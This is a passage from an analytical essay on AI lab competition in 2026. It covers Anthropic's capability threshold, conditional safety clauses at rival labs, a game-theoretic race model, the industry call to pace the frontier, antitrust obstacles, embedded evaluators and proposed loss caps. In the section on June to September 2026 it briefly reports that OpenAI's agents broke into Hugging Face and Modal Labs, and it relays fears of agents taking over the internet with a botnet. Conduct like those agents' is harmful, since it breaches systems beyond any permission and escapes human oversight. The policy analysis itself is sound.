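The meaning of "highly capable" has changed several times since February 2026. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of it and further acceleration likely.

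Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Two years of such progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. Anthropic also said in July that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but the overall pace stayed level because progress had slowed for other reasons. A lab could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research and remain below the threshold.

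Anthropic nevertheless decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the decision through the company's filings for its stock market listing. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what current models had done. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement by the company.

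METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the line by 15 July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the line by then.

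Anthropic probably doesn't have to delay now. It hasn't named the future models it has in mind or said when it expects them, and it was still "evaluating the implications" of the decision. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no rival was close, which is unlikely while OpenAI's models rival its own. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks, and Amodei said he might extend the delay (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This delay was voluntary, so it supports the defenders' view that the company can be more careful than its rules require, but Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes.

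### Rivals' conduct in the other labs' policies

Anthropic was not the first lab to make its safeguards depend on what others did. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes some of its measures as recommendations for the industry collectively. Google DeepMind argues that these protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on whether they do. The framework sets no procedure for deciding this.

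OpenAI added a more precise clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for those abilities. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing this.

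On paper, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's appendix. OpenAI starts with a requirement and may relax it after a rival has misbehaved. Under Anthropic's new policy, the strictest standards start as recommendations and become binding only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its serious rivals are careful. The possibility that a rival might be careless next year is enough to keep them as recommendations.

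OpenAI's clause has its own weakness, because it compares OpenAI's safeguards with those of the least careful competitor. If that competitor has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI alone judges whether it is met, and a company can always argue that it adds very little to a danger that already exists.

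Each of these clauses is understandable on its own, but through them three leading labs have told one another that their caution may depend on how careful competitors are. This could help coordination, since a lab that behaves well gives the others less excuse to relax. But one reckless developer, perhaps a company that never signed any commitment, could also lead all three to loosen their rules.

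### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows with simple mathematics why a lab's caution might depend on its lead. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters. The model has three main quantities:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which stands for its skill and resources.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. If it wins, *s* is the chance that its AI is safe. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins.
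- All the teams share a level of enmity, *e*, from 0 to 1. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory no better than disaster.

Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities and *e* = 1. The leader has a capability of 0.9 and the rival 0.6. If the rival abandons all precautions, its speed is 0.6. The leader's speed is 0.9 − *s*, so it can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 and still win, counting a tie as a win for the leader. It has no reason to choose a lower level, which wouldAdd to the risk of disaster without improving its chance of winning. At a safety level of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

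Suppose the leader is more careful and chooses a safety level of 0.5, which reduces its speed to 0.4. The rival can now win with a safety level just under 0.2, which gives it nearly a 20% chance of the outcome it wants. Letting the leader win is worth nothing to the rival, so it races. The leader's extra caution has made matters worse because a less careful lab wins, which is a simplified version of Anthropic's argument for version 3.0.

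If the rival's capability increases to 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The leader is more dangerous only because the rival is closer behind, since its own capability and goals haven't changed.

Less hostility would help. Call the gap in capability *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can beat it with a safety level just under *s* − *d*, or accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The rival prefers to race if

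*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d* / *e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of *d* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. Critch's worry about labs that intend a pivotal act fits this model, because a lab that expects its rival to disable it by force has more reason to fear the rival's victory, which means a higher *e*.

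Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams usually increase the danger. When every team's capability is public, this is because the two best teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At maximum enmity, the average safety level falls from 33% to 17%. But when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, more teams can reduce the danger.

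They also found, more surprisingly, that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. At maximum enmity, it is also safer for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's, because a team that knows exactly how close its rival is can tell how much safety it must give up to win. When enmity is low, public information is sometimes safer.

This result is awkward for Anthropic's appendix, which depends on Anthropic knowing how far ahead it is. A lab that sees it has a comfortable lead can slow down, but the same information lets close competitors work out how much to skimp on safety. But the finding is about sharing information on capability, not safeguards. Labs could tell each other how they protect their models, which the appendix's second scenario requires, while revealing much less about how strong those models are.

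The model describes a single race with one winner, so labs can't learn from a near miss or punish a competitor that cheats. It leaves out governments and binding agreements. It also assumes that a given level of safety always slows a lab by the same amount, whereas research can reduce that delay. Its numbers have no natural units, so nobody can measure a lab's capability as 0.9 and read off a probability of disaster.

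It also omits any reward for being careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that such rewards are strong and calls their effect a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If caution attracts talented staff, it adds to a lab's capability as well as slowing the lab down, so the trade-off is less harsh than in the model. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but the quick spread of scaling policies after 2023 is some evidence for it. Anthropic's influence could also make other labs less careful, as GovAI's analysts fear, if they copy version 3.0 as readily as they copied the original.

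The model is also too optimistic about leaders because it leaves out what a lab gains by extending its lead. Without those gains, even a selfish leader uses its whole lead for safety, which is about as much as Anthropic's first promise requires. In practice, a lab that slows down loses revenue and the use of a better model in its own research, even when no rival can catch it. Keeping the promise would therefore be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, though a smaller one than under its 2023 policy, which required it to stay halted even after rivals had overtaken it.

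## The 2026 call to slow down, and what followed

By early 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each said in writing that their caution might depend on how careful their rivals were. A joint slowdown would suit such companies better than a solitary one, and in the summer their leaders began publicly asking for it. If rivals can agree to slow down, nobody has to stop them by force, so this attempt is the best test so far of whether the world could do without a pivotal act.

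### A promise from 2018 and a letter from 2023

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most generous promise any lab has made to a competitor. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but suggests that the promise would typically apply once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

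If OpenAI kept this promise, it would achieve part of a pivotal act's purpose without coercion. The leading lab would lose one of its closest competitors and gain that competitor's help, though it would still face competition from everyone else.

The clause remained in OpenAI's Charter after the company restructured in October 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that don't mention stepping aside, and described itself as a much larger force in the world than it had been a few years earlier (Euronews, 2026). But the Charter was still on its website in late June with the clause intact, so OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is value-aligned and close enough to AGI to trigger the clause, and it has never announced that one qualifies.

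The other early test came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, used an open letter to ask every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no lab paused. Musk announced xAI, a new competitor, that July.

In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei still argues that a six-month pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He says labs would have had no good use for the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not deceive or act in the world coherently enough to teach researchers much about alignment. This is plausible for laboratory research but less convincing for everything else, because governments and labs could have used the six months to start on the verification methods and laws whose absence Amodei now regrets.

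### From June to September 2026

Anthropic moved first, calling on 4 June for a global agreement to slow down or temporarily pause frontier development and warning that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The legal publication Lawfare quotes Anthropic's statement that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a striking offer from a market leader, but Anthropic gives up nothing until another developer accepts it.

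On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and told a podcast that the labs might have to pace development to give society time to harden its defences. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the standard model of this problem, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, yet all would prefer that nobody raced.

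A week later, employees of the labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei also signed, and Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that other senior executives did too, so the letter had some support from management as well as staff.

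The signatories asked for less than many headlines implied. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate change of pace. His *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a post by one signatory, Dean Ball, who wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's". On that reading, a lab could speed up considerably and still be pacing itself, as long as it would otherwise have sped up even more.

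Outside pressure also grew. On 4 September, in a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together to avert a catastrophe. A week later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A pause therefore had some commercial appeal, because less training would have freed chips for customers.

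Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents no better aligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

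1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access close to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help to be legal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, and find ways to verify it.

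Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies came within hours. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. About an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

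The details included what "slow" meant and who would slow down first. None of the three replies put a limit on its writer's own lab. Altman did give something up in an interview released the same day, when he said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

### Washington declines to help

The White House opposed a slowdown. That Saturday night David Sacks, the Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call to slow down was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to get rules that keep out competitors. President Trump rejected the calls the next day, citing competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on two television programmes that he opposed a moratorium and that safety was the companies'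 responsibility. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that Congress already had a draft of the antitrust bill the labs wanted, but that the AI bill due for a vote that week concerned who pays for data centres' electricity.

At a conference on 15 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the labs most of their chips, gave the opposite advice to Amodei's: "Run as fast as you can." Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the exchange. Two weeks later Huang and Amodei both signed the White House Accord, which doesn't require anyone to slow down.

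Sacks's dare was fair for anything a lab can do alone, such as letting evaluators in. But it didn't address the labs' main worry, slowing down alone. To avoid that, OpenAI and Anthropic needed either an agreement or a law, and the government had just ruled out a law.

### Whether an agreement would be legal

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A company may decide on its own to slow down, or to copy a rival that has. But if four rivals agree to train weaker models or release them later, they are agreeing to limit what they sell, as a cartel does, and good motives are not a reliable defence.

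Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter labs even from clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests and information sharing. Lawfare's analysis treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case because it may be the most valuable form of cooperation and also raises the most serious legal problem.

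On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

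The public statements are weak evidence of a conspiracy, since the executives praised an essay and promised nothing specific. But the suit could hinder coordination even if it fails. Real coordination would require the labs to tell one another exactly what they will refrain from doing, and every such detail would strengthen the next plaintiff's case.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same limits on every lab would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another, so the labs have a respectable reason to ask for legislation. Antitrust is a poor excuse for not acting alone, however, and Anthropic and OpenAI both took some steps alone that autumn.

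### Evaluators inside the labs

Each lab would also want proof that the others were keeping to a limit. The most promising source of that proof is embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR employees such access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

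A lab needs some power to redact if it is going to show outsiders its most valuable secrets. Delay could do more harm than redaction. If evaluators find that a lab is breaking a limit, its rivals need to know within days, because a few weeks of unrestricted training might decide who leads.

The comparison with banks also slightly overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can restrict what a bank does. METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and its only sanction is to publish or leave.

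Still, METR now has people inside both companies. In principle, it could tell each company whether the other was keeping an agreement without revealing how either trains its models, though it has no such agreement to check yet. A lab seriously considering a secret pivotal act would have had good reason to keep such evaluators out.

### A common yardstick

A limit also needs a unit. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence".

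Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training.

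| Stage | Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 2026 models | about 0.76 | about 2.1 | Solutions to hard mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Abilities that nobody can yet foresee |

The losses come from 苏's (2026) summary of OpenAI's data in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, and the perplexities are calculated from them. Small differences in loss evidently correspond to large differences in ability. Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to go below a given loss until their monitoring of AI behaviour met a definite standard.

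OpenAI made a real concession by publishing the figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. It also quotes a METR researcher who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

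Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and two objections, which the Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarises. First, each lab tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI can't be compared with 0.76 at Anthropic. Second, a cap on pretraining would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The improvement came after pretraining, so a cap on loss would not have prevented it.

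The first objection seems fixable, since an outside evaluator could keep a common set of test material that no lab had seen. The second is more serious because a workable limit would probably have to combine several measures, and each added measure would give the labs something else to argue about.

Two fierce competitors had nevertheless shown each other some of their most closely guarded data within two weeks. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, very hostile teams take more risks when they know exactly how close their rivals are. The data that would make a limit possible could therefore make the race more dangerous if no limit follows.

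### The November proposals

On 30 November, the labs spoke up again. Amodei's second essay on pacing outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first.

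Altman and Greg Brockman instead argued, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Such a limit would forbid the overwhelmingly superior system that the more ambitious versions of a pivotal act require. But OpenAI put no number on the limit and named no one to enforce it. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on technology and education, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

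Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

Sacks objected that Amodei's plan was obvious regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that a big lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but the many firms that make small custom models can't. He had complained in October about a bill, written by Anthropic, that would count any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his fear that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

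He has a point about the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that level in 2023, and training on that scale gets cheaper every year. Raising the threshold over time would meet his objection, but Anthropic would still be among the first companies to face the waiting period and the government's power to block training.

Other parts of the plan also fit badly with regulatory capture. An established company that wanted protection would normally ask for one lenient federal law that overrode state laws, and for immunity if it complied. Amodei instead wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect companies from liability, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) still reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Congress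 had passed no new law by 2 December, eleven weeks after the first essay.

### What the labs did and what they asked for

| Lab | What it did itself | What it asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admitted METR's staff; delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; moved staff to safety work; began a trial of a 14-day wait | Binding law for every frontier lab; a wait of 60 to 90 days; talks with China |
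| OpenAI | Halted some training twice; cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra; admitted four evaluators; published its loss data | Shared limits on capability, with proof of safeguards before each one |
| Google DeepMind | Signed the White House Accord through Google | A global pact on human control |
| xAI | Signed the White House Accord | Support for Amodei's September proposal |

Some of the entries in the second column began before the September call. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported OpenAI's first halt on 18 August, more than three weeks before Amodei's essay, and the Hugging Face attack is enough to explain it. OpenAI's second halt and the cancellation came after the call, but each was triggered by the behaviour of a particular model. The evaluators, the published data and Anthropic's delay are more closely connected to the call.

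Anthropic's delay is probably the one its spokesperson had mentioned to Mills a week earlier without giving its length. Amodei wanted the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap between labs is three months, he has put about half of it at risk, which compares well with anything else in the labs' record.

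The staff reassignments may matter more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Such people are scarce, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have found an easier way to get it.

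The 14-day wait is much cheaper, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that a new model would make research *k* times faster, and that a lab waits *w* days before using it. The lab works at its old speed during the wait, so it loses

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

If the model speeds research up by 20%, a 14-day wait sets a lab back just over two days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is seven days. The 90-day wait that Amodei wants for everybody would cause delays of 15 and 45 days. The rule is sensible in one respect, because it slows a lab most when AI is contributing most to its research. But the wait Anthropic has so far imposed on itself is less than a quarter of the shortest one it recommends for the industry.

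### Did development slow down?

The public record since September shows no sign of a slowdown. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The first of the four came out around the time Google signed the Accord. Anthropic followed its June release of Fable 5 with new versions in September and November. OpenAI cancelled one model and released the next within two months.

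Release dates are an imperfect measure of whether labs slowed down. Labs trained most of these models before or soon after the call, and a version number is a poor guide to the size of an improvement. A delay that Anthropic imposed in November will affect models that the public would otherwise have seen in 2027.

Pretraining loss is a better guide to the underlying pace. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used OpenAI's figures to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws would have predicted that the decline would slow. Most of the 2026 period came before September, so the calculation shows how fast OpenAI was moving when Altman agreed to pace the frontier, but doesn't show what he did afterward.

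Pachocki attributed most of this year's acceleration to long-running research and computing power, and only a small part to automation by AI. If he is right, a speed limit aimed at AI-driven research would leave most of that acceleration in place, at least for now.

Anthropic's spending supports the same conclusion. It disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in the securities filing covered by Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic may have signed many of these contracts before the call, and it could use the chips for safety research or for serving customers. But a company expecting to grow slowly wouldn't have taken on obligations of this size.

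This doesn't prove that the call had no effect, since the labs might have moved even faster without it. OpenAI's halts and Anthropic's six weeks did slow the labs, though the overall pace was rising for other reasons.

### Investors, China and the labs outside

Investors have so far been less of an obstacle than the labs' critics would expect. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought that better security was worth a six-week delay, or that the delay would cost Anthropic almost nothing. A year's delay would be different, because the company would have to pay for a year of computing power without a better model to sell.

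Competition from China limits how long American labs could wait, even if they acted together. Amodei concedes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, those developers will pull ahead. The American labs would therefore have to finish their safety work within that lead, which resembles the condition a single lab would have to meet to carry out a pivotal act.

He also writes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. If the United States leads China by less than that, his plan requires it to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. He supports tighter export controls on chips to lengthen the lead. In September, the United States set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a useful start on cooperation but falls far short of inspecting each other's training runs. The Chinese government may also be less willing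 to cooperate if it sees the export controls as an attempt to hold it back.

Developers who stay out pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Amodei says only a law can ensure that everyone complies, and within the United States he is probably right. A voluntary pact would reward any company that refused to join, particularly one close enough to the frontier to attract the others' impatient researchers and customers. Companies that joined might not comply either, as Musk signed the 2023 letter and had a rival lab within months.

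### Coordination or talk?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) puts the sceptical case well. He grants that Amodei's concern was genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that keep its rivals behind it. Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself. Berkowitz adds a motive that applies to all the labs. Public anger was rising, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal, so a slowdown designed by the labs may have looked better than the alternative.

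Some of the people who share Anthropic's fears have also lost patience with it. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them.

The case for real coordination rests on the sequence of events. Anthropic offered evaluators access in September and admitted them in October, and OpenAI admitted its own in November. OpenAI published its loss data, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. In each case one lab made itself more exposed and a direct competitor followed, though no contract or law required it. Amodei would call this a race to the top. Rivals who distrust each other often begin to cooperate this way, with small steps that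 would do limited harm if the other side didn't respond.

Both accounts can be partly true, since a company may sincerely want a rule that also suits it. But the reciprocal steps have all concerned transparency. No lab has yet slowed its training because another did, and Google DeepMind and xAI, which the other two would need in any agreement, have announced no comparable sacrifice. The labs have mostly asked for the government to bind them all. That is some evidence that they are not planning to act alone, and much weaker evidence that they could restrain themselves if the government kept refusing.

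Anthropic faces the next test in January, when it will decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin the delayed training run. By then, OpenAI and Google will have had six weeks to wait with it or pull ahead.

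## Plans for decisive advantage, and how states respond

The labs have asked for binding rules, which would be strange for a company that meant to end the race by itself. But their founders have been writing since 2015 about what would happen if one developer got far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. In 2026 the US government acted twice against Anthropic, which gives some idea of how a state would respond to a lab that actually tried to gain such a lead.

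### The OpenAI founders' emails

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that, if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and some had begun to fear one another. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiations showed otherwise. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind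 might create. They thought it was a bad idea to build a company that would let Musk create one himself.

OpenAI's founders evidently accepted one premise of a pivotal act, that whoever built AGI first might be able to dominate everyone else. In his email, Altman gave a reason to build it before Google but no hint of what OpenAI would then do about Google or anyone else. Sutskever and Brockman wanted to make sure that nobody could use such power. They saw the danger as decisive action by a company, or by one man in control of it.

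They also thought AGI would be cheap by today's standards. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that there was reason to believe AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. A few rich backers could have paid for that. Anthropic's disclosed spending commitments now come to almost ninety times as much, so a frontier lab needs many suppliers and investors. It would have to deceive them or win them over before it acted alone.

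Private emails are better evidence than public statements because people think less about how outsiders will react when writing them. But these emails are old and cover only one lab.

### An advantage for democracies

Dario Amodei came closer to proposing a decisive advantage in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. He hoped the democracies could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

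This plan would have much the same effect as a pivotal act. A lead that might last only a short time would change the strategic situation permanently, and rivals would stop competing. But states would carry out the plan through alliances, bargaining and deterrence, probably over years. Amodei wanted to stop autocracies from dominating the world with AI, whereas a pivotal act is meant to stop anyone from building an unsafe system. Under his plan, the coalition's own companies could keep racing one another, and one of them could still build an unsafe system.

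Amodei and the research organisation RAND call this strategy the "entente". Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, writes that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that, ethics aside, it would damage American security. His main objection is that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the winner might get a system it couldn't use. In that case a pivotal act would also fail, because the winner's lead would run out before the system was safe.

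In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI, but he set firmer limits. He argued that they should use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also counted AI companies among the actors that might use AI to seize power, and suggested that they publicly promise not to do certain things, such as privately building or stockpiling military hardware. Such a promise would rule out some preparations for a pivotal act, but he offered it as an idea for the industry and didn't commit Anthropic to it.

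A critic in Current Affairs found Amodei's view of international relations, in which good democracies stop bad autocracies, shockingly simplistic, and objected that he was handing a terrible power to the American military. This is a serious problem for the entente, which is only as safe as the governments in it. Within weeks of the essay, the Pentagon was threatening to punish Anthropic for keeping two of the limits Amodei had defended.

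In June, Amodei raised the danger again in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warning of "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors", made possible by AI's rapid progress and the power that intelligence confers. This nearly describes a pivotal act by someone with bad intentions. He proposed laws and stronger civil liberties as remedies, and did not suggest that a careful company should strike first.

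### Superintelligence before products

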